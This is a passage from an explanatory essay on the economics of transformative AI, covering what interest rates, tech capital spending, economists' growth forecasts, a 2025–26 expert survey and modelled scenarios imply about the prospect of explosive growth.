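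A reader answered that a journal's referees would have found the errors before publication, and that an independent editor would have decided whether the authors had dealt with them. After publication, far fewer people read a critique than the original. The exchange supports the reader's point, because titotal had planned to ignore the forecast until a video about it drew millions of views. Open criticism is faster, though. The online review took under three months, while Nordhaus's paper took six years. But nobody has to provide open criticism, and authors can ignore any part of it.

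Cowen did not accept formal models uncritically either. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Jones's growth model predicts explosive growth if the population, and so the supply of researchers, rises tenfold. Cowen rejected the model as "far too much a one-factor model" and said that innovation depends on the quality of the best people and institutions. The objection is legitimate, but it means even a refereed model from a leading growth theorist would not have been enough to persuade him. Still, by 2026 he had signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

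### Whether the norms caused the neglect

The best evidence that the norms mattered is a survey of economists by Peter Andre and Armin Falk, which Noy and Noy cite. A majority wanted more risky and interdisciplinary research, and more work on important questions even if causal identification was somewhat weaker. If most economists would like to see such work and few produce it, incentives are a likely reason. These incentives affect young economists most, and Noy and Noy warn that research on the distant future is a bad career move for a doctoral student who wants an academic job.

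But economists have studied climate change for decades under the same norms. The norms narrowed their work towards smooth damage formulas and carbon taxes, but did not keep them away from the subject. Timing is also a problem for the explanation. Noy and Noy date the norms to the past 30 to 50 years and describe earlier economists as more open in their methods, yet economists did not take up Good's argument when he published it in 1965.

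The arguments also had weaknesses that a fair referee could have objected to under any norms. Even Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, the fullest statement of the case at that point, gave no estimate of the return on reinvestment. An economist reading it then could reasonably have asked for more evidence, but had much less reason to conclude that the return was low.

Economics journals may also have rejected few papers on the subject because they received few. In the forum debate about his paper, Thorstad advised believers in explosive growth to publish in leading economics journals. One participant replied that several people had considered making their case to economists, and that he had argued against it as a poor use of time. He expected that economists would find the premise crazy and that believers would learn little from them.

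The norms explain well why interested economists published so little, and why they published it in books and working papers, but they don't explain well why so few were interested. Noy and Noy themselves thought that most economists had never heard of the wider case for studying the distant future. Tenured professors could have taken up the intelligence explosion without risking their jobs, and anyone could have written about it on a blog, where there are no referees. Hanson, Caplan, Kling and Cowen blogged about it, but very few of their colleagues joined them.

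## What interest rates and investment say about expectations

Economists tend to trust market prices more than scenarios, because people who trade with their own money lose money when they are wrong. If investors expected an intelligence explosion to transform the economy within a few decades, they would already be saving and borrowing differently. This should show most clearly in real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

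### How expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose a person consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to c^(−θ), where c is consumption and θ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion from Jones's model of AI and extinction. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. People are also impatient, so they discount next year's well-being at a rate ρ.

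A dollar lent at a real interest rate r grows to e^r dollars in a year. People stop adjusting how much they lend when a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar lent and spent next year:

c₀^(−θ) = e^(−ρ) × e^r × c₁^(−θ)

Taking logarithms, and writing g for the growth rate of consumption, gives

r = ρ + θg

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. With ρ at 1 percent, the rule gives:

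| θ | Real rate if people expect 2% growth | Real rate if people expect 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 41% |

Expecting fast growth raises the yields on long-term bonds, even if the growth is decades away. If θ is 1 and everyone expects 20 years of 2 percent growth followed by ten years of 20 percent, a 30-year bond yields the average of the yearly interest rates, which is 9 percent instead of 3.

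The effect is much smaller if people think fast growth is merely possible. A promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays ordinary and 7 cents if it takes off. If investors think the two are equally likely, they pay 24 cents, which is a yield of 4.8 percent. If they give the takeoff a 10 percent chance, the yield is 3.3 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the 3 percent they would get if they expected only ordinary growth. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but investors may still consider it possible.

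Rates should also rise if people think extinction is likely, because they have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. If the yearly chance of extinction is δ, the rule becomes r = ρ + δ + θg. A 2 percent chance each year, or about 45 percent over 30 years, raises the rate by two percentage points. A 10 percent chance over the whole 30 years raises it by only about a third of a point.

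### The evidence from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know). They argued that the prospect of either great prosperity or extinction would raise real interest rates, yet real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. So either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

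The argument depends on the rule holding in practice, but several earlier studies had found that growth and real rates were only weakly related, or even moved in opposite directions. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, gives two reasons for these findings. First, over a few years, rates drive growth, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy. Second, earlier researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be far off when inflation is changing quickly.

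The three economists instead used ten-year rates on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts, from surveys covering 89 countries, from ordinary bond yields. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

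If θ is about a half, as their average estimate suggests, expected growth of 20 percent would still push the real rate to nearly 12 percent. But this extrapolates a long way, since their main regressions excluded changes in expected growth of more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so many other things move rates too.

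Evidence on how the prospect of extinction affects saving and investment is necessarily indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely.

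Share prices, even those of AI companies, are a worse guide to investors' expectations about AI than bond prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while prosperity would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. The ratio of a share's price to its dividend is roughly 1 / (r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. If each percentage point of growth raises r by more than one point (θ > 1), faster growth lowers that ratio.

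By January 2025, the authors had retitled the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), it still concluded that transformative AI is not coming for some time if one believes the markets. The post objected that economic growth is "not really one thing". The rule assumes that extra consumption loses value at a steady rate as people get richer. But if growth brings new goods, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich people become, and they would keep saving to buy those goods. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but note that a fear of extinction would raise rates even then.

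### Cowen's question

Cowen, who had demanded a formal model from AI risk writers, also asked whether they were betting on their beliefs. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) had already argued that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom, and that anyone who believed in it could profit beforehand by betting that the market would fall.

In August 2026, Cowen renewed the challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. The journalist Tom Chivers had replied that AI would most likely cause a boom, with a small chance that it kills everyone, so betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough, and keeping everything else invested for a boom. He argued that most disasters would include a panic during which the options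 could be sold. He suspected that people who refuse to do this don't really expect things to go so badly.

How much the refusal reveals depends on how likely they think disaster is. Suppose an option pays 20 times its cost in a crash, so it breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5 percent a year. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over 20 years, and thinks half of catastrophes would start with a crash, should add only a quarter of a percentage point to that 5 percent, which makes the option barely a better deal for them than for anyone else. But someone who sees a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within five years should add about five points, and it is fair to ask them Cowen's question.

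Some people who worry about AI do bet on the stock market, but they bet that it will rise. A writer at the newsletter Slow Boring told Cowen that the investment advice he had received from AI safety people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip designer Nvidia. Some of them recommended options that pay out if the whole stock market rises sharply. Cowen considers such bets uninformative because shares earn a normal return on average even for people who are wrong about AI. His objection applies to ordinary shares but not to those options, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply.

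### Whether bond traders would know

Investors have never seen an intelligence explosion, so they can't learn from past mistakes in pricing one. Halperin defended their foresight in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. His example was the reported fall in share prices after a widely read February essay imagined mass layoffs by 2028. The fall suggests that traders look years ahead, but the essay was fiction, and investors who had already thought the matter through would have had little reason to react to it.

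Traders who do foresee an explosion may be unable to correct bond prices. In the earlier example, a trader who sells the 30-year bond short at 41 cents gains 34 cents if everyone else comes to expect the takeoff. But that might take 15 years, and few fund managers could keep their clients that long while losing money. A trader who expects extinction cannot collect afterwards, so to gain from that belief they would have to borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now. Banks won't lend most people enough for this to affect the price of government bonds.

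Uncertainty can also hide expectations of growth. When growth is uncertain, a further term lowers the rate:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where V is the variance of growth. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 2, certain growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 5 percent. If people expect growth of 5 percent on average, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, the rate is only 3 percent. They save more as a precaution, even though they expect to be richer.

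### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen since the argument began. The ten-year rate on American inflation-linked bonds rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year rate was 2.75 percent in March, when Halperin called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. It was about 2.95 percent in late September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

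With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a real rate of 3 percent corresponds to growth of 2 percent, which is ordinary. If the whole increase in the ten-year rate came from the chance that extinction or limitless abundance would make money worthless, that chance would be about 12 percent over ten years.

There is little sign that AI caused the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but over the three-day periods around major AI releases it fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve for none, so they call the increase a puzzle.

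Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found the same pattern in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covers 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. So investors seem to think AI progress matters for the whole economy, but yields moved in the opposite direction to what the simple rule predicts.

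Taken literally, the rule implies that good news about AI makes investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly three points, which is hard to believe. They discuss other explanations, in which AI makes government debt safer or the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of them.

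The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled an economy in which the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little from AI. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If that model is right, low rates are weak evidence about whether investors expect growth of that size.

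### What technology firms' spending implies

Bond prices reflect the views of savers in general. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica and Jonathan Wachter looked instead at the firms paying for AI. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle totaled $155 billion in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025, and the Wachters put it at $755 billion for 2026 and almost $1.1 trillion for 2027. Firms that spend on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their managers must expect that growth.

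The model quantifies this using a milder condition, that the last dollar of investment breaks even. AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, and investors require a 15 percent return, so a dollar of hardware must earn 40 cents a year. If technology doesn't change, each extra machine earns less than the one before. Firms therefore want more capital only in proportion to productivity, and a firm that chooses to triple its capital must believe that productivity has tripled.

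Before the boom, spending of $155 billion a year just replaced worn-out equipment, which implies a stock of $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor B, firms expand the stock by the same factor and then replace what wears out. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B) = 2,452

and B is about 2.7. If the managers are wrong and productivity has not risen at all, the last dollar of hardware earns only about 21 cents a year while losing 25 cents in value. Firms that had borrowed to buy it could not repay the loan from what it earns.

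The Wachters then suppose that a further jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Output added by AI by 2030 | Extra growth a year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

Only the first jump comes from the firms' investment data. The lower two rows depend on the 50 percent figure, which the Wachters chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even their "singularity" falls well short of explosive growth, and the model doesn't include self-improvement.

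They derive their long-run growth rate of about 7 percent a year from share prices. They take 8 percent as the real return that shareholders require and subtract a dividend yield of 1 percent, which leaves 7 percent for dividend growth. They attribute this growth to further jumps in AI productivity, which have a 4 percent chance of occurring each year. The required return includes an assumed premium of five points for the risk of holding shares. With a premium of three points, long-run growth would be under 5 percent. The long-run rate would apply to the whole economy only once AI made up nearly all of it.

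Managers can also be wrong together, as they were when telephone companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If each firm expects to win the race, all of them will build too much. Applied to single firms, the calculation gives a productivity gain of 2 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, and the two firms are unlikely both to be right about the same technology.

### Why bonds and investment can point to different futures

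The spending and the bond yields can be reconciled if investors expect the moderate scenario, which is enough to justify the investment through 2027 but adds only 5 percent to output by 2030. Spread over the life of a 30-year bond, that gain would raise the yield by about 0.2 percentage points if θ is 1. Halperin likewise thought AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s, with growth far below 30 percent.

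Expectations of larger growth can also have little effect on safe interest rates. The Wachters consider an economy that consists almost entirely of AI, in which consumption has a 4 percent chance each year of nearly doubling. That chance adds 3.7 percentage points to average growth. If the extra growth were steady, the simple rule with θ at 1 would imply an interest rate 3.7 points higher. But the Wachters use a separate number for risk aversion, and when they set it at 3, the safe rate rises by only about half a point. Cautious people plan for the many years in which no jump comes, so they keep saving. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

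Government bond yields may rise even less, because faster growth makes it easier for a government to pay its debts. If AI raised American growth by two percentage points, public debt after 30 years would be about 65 percent of output instead of 120 percent. The Wachters estimate that the lower risk of default could cancel 0.2 to 0.4 points of the half-point rise in rates, leaving 0.1 to 0.3 points.

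## What economists forecast, and how AI specialists differ

Interest rates and investment are only indirect evidence of what people expect. Economists have also published direct forecasts of how much AI will add to growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked economists and AI specialists the same questions.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated that year, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

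The estimate is a product of four numbers. The first three are in Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, and the last is the value that makes the product come to 0.66 percent:

- AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy.
- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks.
- On the tasks where they use it, firms save 27 percent of their labour costs.
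- Labour makes up about 53 percent of the cost of those tasks.

So AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of all tasks, and cuts their total cost by 0.27 × 0.53, or 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.66 percent. Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements, justifies this step. If an activity accounts for 5 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive, the whole economy becomes about 0.5 percent more productive.

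Acemoglu applies the theorem on the assumption that AI makes existing tasks cheaper, which excludes AI that speeds up research. Research and development is about 3.5 percent of American output, so if AI made all of it 27 percent cheaper, the formula would give a one-time productivity gain of about 0.9 percent, equal to the money saved. The formula leaves out the extra discoveries researchers could make with that money, and any better AI systems that then take over more tasks. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because his method omits the feedback that would cause one.

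The small saving per task limits growth as much as the small number of tasks does. Even if firms used AI for every task in the economy, a 27 percent saving on labour costs would raise productivity by 14 percent over the decade, or about 1.3 percent a year, so using AI for more tasks cannot produce explosive growth at that rate of saving.

Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that an easy task has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result, such as transcribing a recording. Diagnosing a patient's cough is hard because it depends heavily on context and the doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Allowing for hard tasks lowered the estimate in Acemoglu's 2024 draft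 from 0.71 to 0.53 percent. But some tasks that are easy in this sense are very difficult for people, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Much AI research also has results that a computer can score, so it may be easier to automate than nursing or teaching.

The inputs also describe the AI of 2023 and 2024, and Acemoglu did not claim that they would hold for every later system. He has since signed a public statement about the prospect of much more powerful AI.

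### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points a year

In November 2025, Tom Cunningham compiled forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. Most economists expected between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, while most people in the AI industry expected between 3 and 30.

The lower forecasts he collected include those from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Goldman Sachs. The two highest came from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI.

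| Forecast | Points added to annual growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Profitable for 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Affects about 10% of output, later perhaps 15% |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | Saves 30% of the cost of the tasks it helps with |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Acemoglu's formula with other inputs, or a repeat of past technology booms |
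| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | Can do most tasks within two decades |

The figures are only roughly comparable. Some refer to total factor productivity and others to output per worker or world output. The 18 and 30 percent in the last two rows are total growth rates, so the amount added by AI is two or three points lower.

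Many of the low forecasts share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe uses almost exactly Acemoglu's first three numbers, and Penn Wharton uses his 23 percent. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and an earlier essay that Korinek co-wrote. When Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula, they got a median of 0.68 points a year, ten times his result.

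The high figures are not quite forecasts either. Korinek and Suh modelled what would follow if AI could do everything, but also a future in which it never can. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" in the United States over the next ten years, though he expected such growth later.

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His table supports this, since the low forecasts assume AI that handles a modest share of today's tasks and the high ones assume AI that handles nearly all of them. AI Frontiers draws a similar contrast between Acemoglu, who expects hard tasks to resist automation, and Korinek, who thinks tasks range continuously from easy to hard and that AI will automate harder ones as computing power grows. On this view, an economist who adopted the industry's expectations about AI would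 also adopt its expectations about growth.

### The survey of 2025–26

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022, made it possible to check. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report the results. Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, whose work on interest rates and growth models appears above, were among the co-authors. Four groups took part:

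- 69 economists, of whom 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology, and two came from a list of especially prominent economists.
- 52 AI experts, made up of 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers.
- 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.
- 401 members of the American public.

The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid participants. They invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference, but weighting cannot correct for any effect that people's opinions about AI had on their willingness to answer.

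The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

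A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios specified what AI could do but not how quickly anyone would adopt it.

On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate progress at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. Their combined 61 percent for moderate or rapid progress was almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent and higher than the superforecasters' 55 percent. Yet the median economist expected growth of only 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025–29 and for 2045–49. Most official and private forecasts for 2025–29 are close to 2 percent.

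For 2025–29, the median economist expected growth of 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate and 3.3 percent under rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.5 percent, which is consistent with the economists' overall forecast. If they had expected 20 percent growth under rapid progress, the average would have been 4.8 percent. Their overall forecast is low mainly because they expect so little extra growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

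### Growth under rapid progress

Reports of the survey give two different figures for growth under rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, it is 3.5 percent, while the abstract by Karger and colleagues has "around 4%". The lower figure is the median economist's forecast for 2045–49. The higher one describes "experts" in general by 2050, and the median superforecaster and AI expert both expected more growth than the median economist:

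| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | Median 10th and 90th percentiles, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The AI experts were more optimistic than the economists, but much less so than the industry insiders in Cunningham's compilation. People who publish forecasts of 20 or 30 percent growth are probably unusual even among AI specialists.

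Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Others mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10 percent, since none ever has.

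Slow adoption explains the 3.3 percent forecast well, because that forecast covers 2025–29 and AI might not reach the rapid scenario's capabilities until the end of 2030. It explains the 3.5 percent forecast less well, because that period starts more than 14 years later. Electrification took about 40 years, but people had to install it, whereas the scenario includes robots that can work in any factory and automated researchers that could improve them. In the growth models of Hanson and of Aghion and colleagues, such machines would raise growth far above 3.5 percent unless some essential tasks still needed people. Because the scenario refers only to "most" tasks, an economist who expects such bottlenecks can consistently forecast moderate growth.

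### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Cunningham's. They combined the economists' forecasts, including each person's stated uncertainty, and split the variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For growth in 2025–29, it came from four sources:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
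| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios account for just over 5 percent of the variance. Disagreement about what AI will do to the economy matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about how capable it will be.

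The small share follows from the small effect that economists expect AI to have. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

p(1 − p)d²

where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the extra growth it brings. If p is 14 percent and d is one percentage point, roughly what the economists expected, the result is 0.12. The total variance is 2.2, so the share is about 5 percent. If d were ten points and nothing else changed, the share would be about 85 percent.

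The same reasoning applies to two economists who disagree about AI. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If an economist at 6.7 percent and one at 20 percent agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. If they agree that it would add 20 points, their forecasts will differ by 2.7 points. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is has much effect on growth forecasts only among people who think AI could greatly change growth.

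Much of the conflict arises because the two studies compared different forecasts. Cunningham compared published forecasts whose assumptions ranged from AI affecting 5 percent of tasks to AI doing everything. Karger and colleagues compared economists with one another, and few of these economists expected growth to change much under any scenario they were given.

The survey's design may also hide some disagreement about capabilities. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely qualifies and another a superintelligence. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about economics. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, which removes most of the difference between fast and explosive growth. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios matters less,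 because separating them would raise the scenarios' share of the variance from about 5 to about 8.5 percent on the median forecasts.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were open to interpretation, but think this had little effect. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that they shared a picture of the future. But slower robotics leaves physical work as a bottleneck, so some of the low growth forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario may be based on a less capable AI than the one in the scenario.

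Such a scenario is hard to take literally. In a draft note, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admitted that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that if it did "things would go bananas". Economists who had spent less time on the subject may have found the scenario even harder to take literally, especially as the survey's web page prominently displayed past growth rates next to the questions.

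A later result supports Karger and colleagues. In February 2026, a separate expert panel thought rapid AI progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same. Raising economists' expectations of AI is therefore unlikely to bring their growth forecasts close to the industry's, at least while they think even rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth.

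### The same economics with different AI

Another way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to use a single economic model and vary the assumptions about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this for the years to 2030. Charles Jones is the growth theorist whose work recurs throughout this dispute. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September, with a note that the views are the authors' own.

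In their model, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can do × share of that work for which people use it × gain per task

This is Acemoglu's multiplication in slightly different terms. The gain per task is expressed as a logarithm, so 0.3 means a 35 percent increase in productivity and 0.8 means a 123 percent increase.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
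|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
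| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Output rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) puts American output in January 2030 at $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario and $33.6 trillion without AI.

The modest scenario gives almost the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but by 2030 instead of 2034. The extreme scenario multiplies the approximate gain by 20. More capable AI accounts for a factor of 6.7, since it can do 2.5 times as many tasks with 2.7 times the gain on each, and wider adoption accounts for the other factor of three. So Cunningham is right that assumptions about AI can produce most of the range without any change in the economics. But the rest depends on adoption, which the economists in the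 survey doubted most.

The survey's 3.3 percent is an average for 2025–29, and in the scenarios almost all of the acceleration comes after 2027. Averaged over the same five years, growth is roughly 3.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 8 percent in the extreme one. The economists' forecast under rapid progress is therefore close to the substantial scenario for this decade, but unlike that scenario, it puts growth at about the same rate 20 years later.

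None of the scenarios includes an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues write that any gains from recursive self-improvement are "hard-coded" into the assumed gain per task. In the model, AI also speeds up research, but new ideas do not make AI more capable, and physical tasks hold research back. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The authors call this a likely lower bound and say that the model cannot generate the explosions described by Aghion and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues. Both of those papers share a co-author with this one.

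The scenarios are also not forecasts. The authors give them no probabilities and assumed most of the values for 2030. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, and the authors measure how much work AI already affects from the use of its own model, Claude. This is a reason for caution about the choice of scenarios, although readers can change the inputs and recalculate the results.

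In August 2026, the team also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When the researchers put the median answers into the model, the results came close to the substantial scenario. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for average growth in 2025–29, the median answer was 2.4 percent, more than a percentage point below that scenario's average. The two surveys had different samples and took place more than five months apart, and the model leaves out recessions and political trouble, which people may have had in mind. But people may also expect more from AI than their growth forecasts imply, because they have never worked out what their beliefs about AI would mean for growth. Asking economists for the same inputs would show whether the same is true of them.

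## Attempts to settle the disagreement by argument

Since 2022, sceptics and believers have debated in print, competed in a forecasting tournament and spent two months in supervised discussion, but their forecasts have hardly moved. They came to understand each other fairly well, so unfamiliarity with each other's best arguments probably doesn't fully explain why economists and AI specialists give different forecasts.

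### The Clancy–Besiroglu dialogue

In the spring of 2023, the economist Matt Clancy, who writes a running review of research on innovation, debated Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the review of the case for explosive growth with Ege Erdil. The magazine Asterisk published the exchange in June as *The Great Inflection?*. Besiroglu began by defining the AI they would discuss as able to do most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing experiments. He defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average of the past century for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if such AI arrives. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that on growth near the low end of the definition.

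Besiroglu's first premise was that growth has accelerated before, with farming and again with industry, and that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Clancy accepted this record but doubted its relevance, because a sudden influx of intelligence had not caused any of those episodes. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers had each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2 percent.

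Besiroglu answered with his second premise, the old loop between people and ideas. He argued that electricity and computers never restarted the loop because they could not replace workers in general, but that AI could replace them and so restart it. Clancy agreed that growth models imply this, so he did not call explosive growth impossible. But he did not trust the models so far outside the experience they were built to explain. A simplification that is harmless at 2 percent growth might matter a great deal at 20 percent.

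Clancy took his central premise from the task model of Aghion and colleagues, in which steady automation does not necessarily speed up growth. In his version, automating 1 percent of research tasks each year frees just enough labour to offset ideas getting 1 percent harder to find, so growth stays at 2 percent. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or complete.

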